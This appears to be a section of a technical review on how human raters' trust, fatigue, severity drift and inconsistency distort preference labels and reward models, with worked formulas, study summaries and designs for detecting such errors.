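### Five days with the same assistant

Five short conversations in one sitting might be too few for trust to grow. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and participants rated the assistant afterwards.

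| What participants rated | Change per session (points) | Change from day 1 to day 5 at that rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Its competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Its usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Readiness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its responses | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four increases were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations per session, but each was statistically significant. The study also tested whether people would warm to an assistant more if it had information about them. Some participants talked to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, others to one that received information from a questionnaire, and the rest to one with no information about them. Closeness, competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. This makes the result more relevant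 to raters, who usually judge models that keep no information about them.

This is the best evidence for a gradual rise in trust, but participants came to think better of the assistant without finding its replies any more appropriate. Raters are judging replies when they give a preference label or score one answer, so growing trust may affect those judgements less than it affects overall ratings of a model.

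Perceived competence may have risen because participants learned to ask better questions and got better advice. Nobody independently measured the quality of the advice. Each day also had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, and the assistant may have been more helpful on some topics than others. The analysis left out the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out after the first session. If people who were losing patience with the assistant were more likely to leave, excluding them would make the average trend look too favourable.

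### First impressions

If trust depends on early experience, the order in which a rater meets a model's errors should matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with a task close to rating. Participants looked at 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name, and said how confident they were that the name was correct. The names supposedly came from an image classifier, but an entomologist on the team had written them. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

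Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. The researchers analysed results from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology.

Order affected trust only among trained participants. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it hardly recovered even though almost every later name was right. At the end, 21 of the 28 trained participants who saw correct names first said their trust had fallen, as it should have. Only 8 of the 27 who saw errors first said their trust had risen. One person in this second group noticed the improvement but considered the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

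Novices trusted the system more than trained participants did, whatever the order, and greatly overestimated its accuracy. They probably couldn't recognise most of its errors. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues if expert knowledge works as a kind of feedback, so that only people who can recognise errors adjust their trust. If a new model's first ten answers happen to be bad, a specialist may therefore mark it down for weeks, while a less knowledgeable crowd worker may not react at all.

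Nourani and colleagues found in an earlier experiment, which did not account for expertise, that good and bad first impressions can both affect reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise states that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. But the first few suggestions made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment described earlier, perhaps because the crowd workers, like the novices, could not tell which suggestions were wrong.

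#### Expectations that carry over

People also form expectations about a model on one kind of task and apply them to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI system, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Participants whose estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task typically began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

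Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. To see what this means, suppose a rater expects a model to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 16 correct answers out of 20. They then see ten answers, of which five are right:

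new estimate = (16 + 5) / (20 + 10) = 70%

Someone who updates at half that rate will still expect 75%. Raters may keep expecting the old quality for some time if a developer replaces the model mid-project without telling them, whether the new version is worse or better.

### From trust to accepting errors

These studies leave open whether a person's trust at one moment affects what they accept next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both trust and acceptance as people worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, chose a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Some participants answered school science questions, while others were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

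When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often if they had reported more trust in it after the previous problem. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task and the assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They also made mistakes when their trust was low, rejecting 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

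The correlations make the link look stronger than it is for individuals, because Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the results of everyone who reported the same level of trust, which removes most of the individual variation. Some people may also be both more trusting and quicker to change their minds throughout, so their trust may not have caused the switch.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that trust discourages thought. When people answering science questions reported trust above 8, the researchers made them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could choose. These people then made better decisions about when to follow the AI. When trust was below 5, the researchers instead delayed the AI's answer by ten seconds and displayed a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help. Because the two delays came at different points, the comparison does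 not prove that a pause to reflect helps only when trust is high.

### Automation complacency

Engineers and psychologists studied a similar problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a pilot who is busy with the radio has less attention for an autopilot that has never failed.

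A rater's situation is different because judging the outputs is the whole job. There is nothing else on the screen to watch, so the classic conditions for complacency are only partly met. But parts of the job can still compete for the rater's attention. A rater who has to read two long answers, write a justification and meet an hourly target may decide to skip checking the references. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which describes a computer simulation of human monitoring, lists variation in the automation's reliability as another known influence. The reliability of language models often varies, which might help to keep raters alert.

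#### How much people check language models

Few studies have directly measured how people's checking changes over a long session with a language model. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another had become careless but started verifying again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts closely match the argument about raters, but they are memories from a few people who were asked about times when they had not checked.

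The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants readily found the defects that caused visible failures but often missed the others, while remaining highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in general ways that couldn't have revealed the defect. Preference raters are in a similar position, because a false sentence in an essay doesn't produce an error message.

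People can also become less careful in their checking within a single conversation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people were least likely to notice that an assistant had broken one of their requirements when it had earlier asked them a question about that part of the task. The question may have made them think the assistant was handling that part correctly.

Survey results are more reassuring. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of respondents said they always verified a language model's answers and 51% said they did so selectively. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always checked factual content, and only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. Some described checking as a habit that had little to do with trust. One wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's response but always checked it. If this habit is common, greater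 trust may not lead to less checking.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded whether people looked at the sources that chat assistants gave for their answers. On every platform, people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4. With ChatGPT, which did best, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. The participants in these studies were different people with different tasks, and someone can verify an answer without touching its links. Still, if people check so little to begin with, greater trust may not reduce their checking by much.

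Long use can make people more suspicious of language models. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), people who had used the models for some time said they assume an answer is wrong until they have checked it. One had stopped using them to find research papers after repeatedly getting invented ones. Users can easily discover that a paper is invented, because a search for it finds nothing, but they can miss a subtly misleading summary and so not learn to distrust the model from it.

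### From taking advice to rating answers

Most of this evidence concerns people who wanted to get something right and could use an AI to help. Raters, by contrast, judge the AI's answer, may be looking for faults, and don't have to act on what it says. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the assistant's output was also meant to change people's minds, which isn't usually the purpose of an answer shown to raters.

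People may be better judges of an assistant than their reliance on it suggests. In the first of those experiments, students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most followed it in the fifth conversation. In the second, where nobody got feedback, participants relied equally on all three assistants but still estimated that the always-right one had made fewer errors. A rater who only records an opinion might therefore register faults that someone taking the assistant's advice would overlook.

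In the study closest to rating, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether 15 AI-generated answers about science articles were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied what participants could consult: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by another AI model, usually in support of the answer.

| Material available | Answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) | Seconds per answer | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 |
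|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5 | 85.7 | 46 | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7 | 83.1 | 33 | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 86.5 | 80.8 | 25 | 5.4 |

The overall accuracy figures don't show the large difference in missed errors. The first two columns together imply that people with an AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with about 26% for those with the full article and 19% for those with the three paragraphs. The AI explanation group also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which kept its overall accuracy up. Confidence was about the same in all three groups.

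People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But Irons and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so accepting answers could have increased trust. Someone who has just approved 13 answers out of 15 has reason to conclude that the AI is accurate. The researchers suggest that trust and acceptance may reinforce each other. The task took 17 minutes on average, and the results do not show whether people accepted more answers as the task went on.

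The evidence therefore suggests more strongly that raters accept too much from the start than that their trust grows gradually. Akbulut and colleagues did find growth, but in people's opinions of an assistant, and other evidence about ratings points the opposite way. Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher, and when users re-rated answers days later, most of the trust ratings they changed went down. Neither result rules out growing trust in a named model, because the Chatbot Arena votes were blind and only eight people re-rated answers.

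Thumbs-up ratings in chat products are probably the most exposed, since users know which assistant they are rating, often lack the knowledge to spot its errors and seldom learn the truth straight away. Yet a developer could easily miss the effect, because trust and severity enter an absolute rating together:

P(approve) = σ(q + T − s)

Suppose an assistant's answers have a quality of 1 and users approve 73% of them. Over a year, users' trust in the assistant and their standards both rise by 0.3. The approval rate stays at 73% because the two increases cancel out. If the developer then launches an equally good assistant under a new name, and users do not yet trust it as much, they will approve only 67% of its answers.

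## What time-dependent errors do to a reward model

Reward-model training gives a tired rater's guess the same weight as a careful judgement. The harm from a wrong guess depends mainly on whether other raters make the same mistake. Random errors weaken the preferences the model learns, but when many raters share an error, the model learns a false preference.

### Random errors shrink the learned gaps

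Suppose answer A is better than answer B by Δ, and raters guess on a share λ of items. The earlier formula for lapses, P = (1 − λ) × σ(Δ) + λ / 2, gives the chance that a rater prefers A. With a Δ of 1, guessing on a fifth of items lowers this chance from 73% to 68%. The reward model then learns the gap that would produce 68% if nobody guessed:

learned gap = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.685 / 0.315) ≈ 0.78

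Guessing pulls the probability towards 50% but not past it, so A still scores higher. Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. At the same rate of guessing, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83, and no learned gap can exceed 2.2, because even a perfect answer loses half of the guessed comparisons.

Raters can also become less sensitive to quality without guessing outright. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) represents this by dividing the gap Δ by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so raters who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would now do so 75% of the time. In simulations, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 did not harm the paper's training method, but raising it to 2.0 did.

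A developer can compensate for random errors by buying more labels. If raters guess on a share λ of items, the number of labels needed to detect the better of two answers of similar quality grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − λ)². Raters who guess on a fifth of items make 56% more labels necessary, and raters who guess on half make four times as many necessary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a similar idea with 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6% differed from what an error-free rater would have chosen. The results followed the same trend as with error-free labels, but less closely, and the paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears.

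Reward models can tolerate a lot of guessing by raters. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test on which chance is 50%. It scored 76% with 50% random labels, 72% with 75%, and 53% when every label was random. The score on difficult chat questions fell more, from 68% with 25% random labels to 55% with 75%.

### Experiments with swapped labels

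Wu, whose choice-swapping experiment on people was described earlier, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset and reversed a random share of the labels, from none to half. Wu then trained reward models on this data using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

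A rater who guesses is wrong half the time, so swapping 10% of labels does the same damage as guessing on 20% of items. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped (%) | Equivalent rate of guessing (%) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Pairs on which the model's choice changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 30 | 60 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 17.4 | 44 |

Swapping 10% of the labels hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, but it reversed the model's preference on about one pair in nine. Most of these reversals must have cancelled out, with nearly as many wrong answers becoming right as right answers becoming wrong. A developer who tracks only accuracy would probably miss them.

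The reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, was more sensitive. The smaller model's margin halved when Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. The formula for guessing predicts that the margin of an ideally fitted model would halve no later than 25%, so the larger model was probably not fitting the swapped labels exactly. Wu suggests that bigger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish that.

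As random errors made the labels less informative, the smaller model's scores depended more on length, an effect the formula doesn't predict. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even the model trained on pure noise tended to rank answers by length. Independent errors can therefore produce a bias if the reward model relies on a simple cue when the labels carry little other information.

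Wu then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers that another language model had written to each of 200 prompts, and evaluated the picks with the model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the scores that every corrupted model gave its own picks rose with the number of candidates, so those scores alone would have suggested steady improvement.

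The original labels were unreliable before any were swapped. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. Participants in the choice-swapping experiment agreed with the original labels 56% of the time. The total error was therefore higher than the swap rate in every condition except the last, where a random half of the labels were swapped, which leaves half of them wrong however accurate they were before. Wu also didn't run a full round of reinforcement learning, in which a model trained against a faulty reward could drift further than one that only picks from 64 candidates.

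### Why close pairs matter most

In another experiment, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest reward margins changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong. The figure was 23% when the swapped labels were on the pairs with the largest margins. This is a harsher test than fatigue, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a guessing rater would get half of them right.

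Presentation order also has the most influence on close pairs. In the earlier example, a preference of 0.3 for the first answer was enough to make the worse answer win when the two differed by only 0.2. If the first answer is better by 3, the same preference only raises its share of choices from 95% to 96%, and a bias of this size could not reverse the result for any clear pair.

Tired raters probably make more of their extra errors on pairs that are close in quality. A rater who skims still sees an obvious failure, because it shows in the first line. Telling two competent answers apart takes careful reading, which a tired rater skips, so an easy cue such as length may decide. If skimming gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.5, a shorter answer that is better by 0.3 wins 45% of the time instead of 57%, while one that is better by 3 still wins 92% of the time. Guessing is an exception because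 it loses more correct labels on clear pairs, but it cannot make the worse answer win more often than the better one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its training method on labels that flip more often in close cases, and describes this as more realistic than flipping all labels equally.

Late in training, a reward model mostly compares answers that one fairly good model wrote to the same prompt. Many of those answers are close in quality, so errors on close pairs matter more than they would if the reward model only had to reject terrible answers.

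### Errors that raters share

If raters favour longer answers only when they are tired, what does the reward model learn from a mixture of fresh and tired labels? Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work this out for any change in a "rater state", meaning a rater's mood, attention and self-control at the time of judging. The reward model fits the average over all the states in the data. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in a changed state, and that state raises the chance of preferring A by δ, then

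observed preference = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without the change. Suppose raters produce 30% of their labels in the last hours of a shift, when they pick the longer of two equally good answers 10 percentage points more often. Then fδ is 0.03, and the longer answer wins 53% of all comparisons.

More labels make the developer's estimate more precise but do not remove this shift, as with the harsher afternoon marks described earlier.

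A preference of 53% corresponds to a learned gap of 0.12 where there should be none. That sounds negligible, but the next stage of training can magnify it. If κ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then at the theoretical end of training

odds of writing A rather than B = original odds × e^(reward gap / κ)

If κ is 0.1, an extra gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A language model that was equally likely to write the long answer or the short one would then write the long one 77% of the time. This κ is only illustrative, and real training stops before the theoretical end point. Under the same formula, random error is less dangerous. If it halves every reward gap, the effect is the same as doubling κ, so the language model moves in the right direction but less far.

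Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on new labels from the same raters would not expose the error. In the example, the raters would again favour the longer answer 53% of the time, so a reward model that had learned this bias would predict their labels better than one that had not.

The algebra holds for any shared shift, but the particular shift Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose is a hypothesis. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no data from preference raters showing this, and their values for f and δ are illustrative. Fatigue, a shared change in taste or a fixed order of items would fit the same equation, and studies of other kinds of rating offer at least some evidence for some of these.

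If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, the variation acts mostly as random error and largely cancels out across raters. It still shrinks the learned reward gap between responses a little. If response A leads response B by 2 for half of the raters and by 0 for the rest, the average preference for A is 69%, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.80 instead of the average gap of 1.

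Training methods designed for random label errors can do worse than ordinary methods when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared ways of training with DPO on Anthropic's data. DPO adjusts the language model directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model. The researchers flipped labels at random in one condition and flipped them to favour shorter answers in another. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped to favour shorter answers, a version of DPO built to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

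### The effective number of raters

Shared conditions also reduce the value of each additional rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation between their labels, beyond what the outputs themselves explain. If ρ is 0, five raters count as five independent raters. If ρ is 0.3, they count as 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. A hundred raters would count as only about 3.3, which is close to the limit of 1 / 0.3 for any number of raters. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 workers belong to groups of 200 with a ρ of 0.1, and together they count as about 48 independent raters.

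Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, but OpenAI's summarisation project gives a rough hint. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If the three raters' errors had been independent, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. Shared habits may explain some of the shortfall, but pairs that are hard for everyone would have the same effect.

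The formula also applies to one person's labels from a single sitting. If a rater gives 100 labels in an afternoon and their errors correlate at 0.1, those labels provide as much information about the average rater's preferences, such as a taste for long answers, as about nine labels from nine different people. A dataset can therefore contain far less independent evidence than its size suggests when a few people supply much of the data, as in WebGPT.

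A high correlation, ρ, makes the estimate less certain, while a shift in the average, fδ, biases it. Recruiting raters who work under different conditions would lower ρ, but this would not change fδ if they all favour longer answers when tired.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Researchers can look for unstable judgements directly when one person has rated the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. Participants in each study spent a little over an hour on it.

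Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 PRISM pairs and 35.7% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

Both figures have caveats. A robustness check in the same paper gives 54.9% for PRISM, from 43,933 pairs. Each of the 8,011 conversations opened with up to four answers, which makes up to about 48,000 pairs, so that larger set may include different models' answers to the same prompt. Scoring a good answer and a bad one differently isn't inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%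 of cases. One person gave 93 to a question about reverse-engineering an app and 12 to a reworded version.

In 44 cases in PRISM, a participant gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One participant said "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 1 and 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot and four to confusion or inattention. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

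#### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters change the final labels. PluriHarms raters who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The researchers then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

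The paper's appendix gives different counts. Compared with a vote among all raters, the result flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent half did. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two, and the effect of removing inconsistent raters may be closer to 11%.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of that person's scores. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters changes the labels and that the difference leans towards leniency, but it does not show that the excluded raters were wrong.

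#### Drift or no clear preference

Neither dataset can show whether people's judgements changed over time. In PluriHarms, each person judged every prompt only once. In PRISM, repeats happened by accident. After the first turn of a conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model side by side, and a model may well answer a greeting in the same words twice, so some of the repeated ratings could come from a single screen. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a 100-point slider adds noise to each person's scores.

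Even when a rater really has scored the same reply twice, a 90 followed by a 50 has at least three explanations. The rater may have become stricter, may have stopped reading carefully, or may never have had a clear opinion of the reply. Drift in severity would shift most second scores in the same direction, and more so after a longer gap. Unclear preferences would shift them up and down equally often, whether the gap was a minute or an hour. Ghafouri and colleagues classified their cases by the content of the exchange and the size of the difference, which doesn't distinguish these explanations.

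The explanations have different consequences for a reward model. If people have no view about greetings, their labels add random error on a low-stakes topic. If everyone becomes more lenient about harm over an hour, the reward model learns to treat harmful answers as more acceptable than a fresh rater would.

### When newer models are rated later

Developers usually rate a new model's outputs after the old model's, so any change in the raters coincides with a change in the model. Suppose a new model is better by 0.3, and raters have become more severe by 0.3 since they judged the old one. The table shows how often they would approve an answer, using σ(q − s).

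| Model | Earlier standard, s = 0 (%) | Later standard, s = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, q = 1 | 73 | 67 |
| New model, q = 1.3 | 79 | 73 |

The developer usually has only two of these four numbers: the old model's result under the earlier standard and the new model's result under the later one. Both are 73%, so the new model seems no better than the old one.

A reward model trained on the pooled ratings makes the same mistake. Answers in the new model's style get the same ratings on average as answers in the old style, so the reward model learns to give no credit for whatever makes the new answers better. If severity had risen by 0.5, it would learn to score the old style 0.2 higher. Drift does much less harm when raters judge both models throughout the project, because their higher standard then lowers both models' ratings about equally.

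Severity can rise by this much in practice, at least among volunteers. Among the Chatbot Arena pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, rejections grew by about as much as a 0.5 rise in severity would produce. Chen and colleagues also looked at 18 unchanged models with many votes. For 17 of them, rejections rose significantly in the pairs that included the model, so anyone who tracked the models one at a time would have concluded that almost all had become worse.

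Chen and colleagues conclude that absolute labels depend on when raters gave them, and that pooling labels across periods or applying one fixed quality threshold mixes different standards. They add that this isn't always a fault, because a developer who wants to know what users accept today should give more weight to today's stricter labels. The same labels are misleading for measuring how much a model has improved since last year.

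Comparing old and new answers directly avoids most of the problem. If raters see an old and a new answer side by side, their severity cancels out, and they choose the new one σ(0.3), or 57%, of the time under either standard. But if they compare old answers only with old ones and new answers only with new ones, the labels don't connect the two periods, and the only link is what the reward model infers the answers have in common.

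Comparing models from different periods through a third model works only if raters' tastes stay the same. Suppose models A and C write identical answers, and model B's answers are 0.5 worse in substance but 1 better in style. In the first year, raters give style a weight of 0.3, so A beats B by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. By the second year, the weight has risen to 0.8, so B beats C by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the two gaps puts A ahead of C by 0.5, although their answers are the same.

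## Detecting and reducing the distortions

Developers can seldom tell from a finished set of preference labels whether the raters were tired or harsher than the month before. To find out, they have to record when each judgement was made and add extra items to the raters' work. These may be repeats, which the same rater has judged before, or frozen references, which are unchanged outputs or models that raters judge again in every period.

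| Possible problem | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Agreement between a rater's first and second answers to repeat items | The rater may remember the item |
| Falling accuracy | Share of right answers on items with a known answer | Many tasks have no known answer |
| Severity drift | Approval of a frozen reference in each period | Misses changes that affect only other kinds of output |
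| Sequential effects | Influence of the previous item's quality, with items in random order | Needs a separate measure of quality |
| Fatigue | Response times and runs of equal answers at each stage of a session | Practice, boredom and a changed mix of answers look similar |

A rater can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent on repeat items but wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also give consistent answers on repeat items, even if the developer meant something else.

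Repeat items can reveal severity drift in absolute ratings if the developer counts changes in each direction. When Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated 80 examples per annotator, one annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so there was no sign of drift. The second annotator changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. This annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on examples from 2026 papers was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The repeats could not have detected a change between days because each was in the same batch as its original.

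### Designing repeat items

If raters recognise a repeated item, they will look more consistent than they are. The experiments on memory for photographs suggest that hiding a repeat among dozens of other items helps prevent this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and saw the responses in reverse order when a pair was repeated. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. In preference labelling, reversing the order also tests whether raters favour the answer shown first. A developer should reverse only half of the repeats, so that the effect of the new order can be separated from the effect of time.

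Raters are less likely to notice a repeated item if it is reworded, but the rewording can change their judgement. In the PluriHarms data, one participant gave a harm rating of 100 out of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Some items are also easier to judge consistently than others. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one person's grammatical labelling of medieval Latin documents, in which stock phrases recur. Labels for the same phrases, made weeks or months apart, agreed at least 99% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit on consistency across the whole collection, because stock phrases are the easiest part to label the same way twice. A developer who repeats only clear-cut pairs will likewise overestimate how consistent raters are overall.

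If raters first judge all the repeated items in the first half-hour of a session, repeats late in the session follow a longer gap than early ones, so agreement between the two judgements could fall because of the gap rather than fatigue. A better design is to take the original judgements from the start of a previous day's session and place each repeat at random in the first or second half of the current one.

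### How many repeats a test needs

Suppose raters agree with their earlier answers 80% of the time in the first half of a session and 70% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a test at the 5% level, a developer needs this many repeats in each half:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, the required number is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 repeats in each half.

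A fall in agreement from 80% to 70% would be a large effect. A rater who guesses between two answers matches their earlier choice half the time, so if raters guess on a share λ of late items, agreement falls to 0.8 − 0.3λ. It reaches 70% only if they guess on a third of late items. If they guess on a tenth, agreement falls to 77%, and detecting that drop takes about 2,900 repeats in each half.

The number of repeats needed is higher in practice because one rater's answers in the same hour tend to be good or bad together. Rearranging the formula for the effective number of raters corrects for this. If each rater contributes 10 repeats to each half, and answers from the same rater and half correlate at 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 420 repeats per half. If a rater makes 200 comparisons in a session and a tenth of them are repeats, that takes 42 sessions.

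Most checks are far smaller. With 40 repeats in each half, agreement would have to fall from 80% to about 52% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had annotators use 24 categories to tag errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips, and repeated 30 clips with three descriptions each. Only eight categories in Italian and two in German came up often enough for the study to report agreement.

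Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing everything would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeats can be informative. They don't say how small the set can be. The calculation suggests that a project with dozens of raters can detect whether raters tire on average, but not identify which ones do.

### What a dataset has to record

A repeat is of little use unless the dataset shows who gave each answer and when. The table compares the information a developer needs with what the Chatbot Arena log analysed by Chen and colleagues contains.

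| Information | Purpose | In the Chatbot Arena log? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Comparing people with themselves | Partly, as a code for a network address |
| Time of each judgement | Separating changes over hours from changes over months | Yes |
| Order of items | Finding the previous item | Yes, for recorded votes |
| Breaks | Separating time at work from time of day | No, though long gaps between votes are a hint |
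| Model version | Ruling out a change in the model | Yes for 106 of 129 model names |
| Prompt and answers | Comparing verdicts on identical items | No |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because each includes ratings of similar prompts by the same person. They report that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or information about time that such tests need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that public preference datasets also usually lack records of what a rater saw earlier and how work was divided between raters. By contrast, CIFAR-10H, the picture-labelling dataset described earlier, includes each worker's answers in order, with response times.

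Timestamps alone are a poor substitute for response times. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) estimated the time spent on each text from the gap between one submission and the next, and discarded gaps shorter than one minute or longer than 20. According to the paper, this method shows the trend but may not give precise times. A developer studying fatigue should keep the long gaps, because they may be breaks.

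### Correcting severity with frozen references

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could correct the verdicts on one unchanged model by measuring the drift on others. They used the 18 models mentioned earlier, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

1. estimated how far rejections rose or fell in each month, using only pairs that did not include the model;
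2. subtracted those monthly changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs; and
3. measured the trend that remained.

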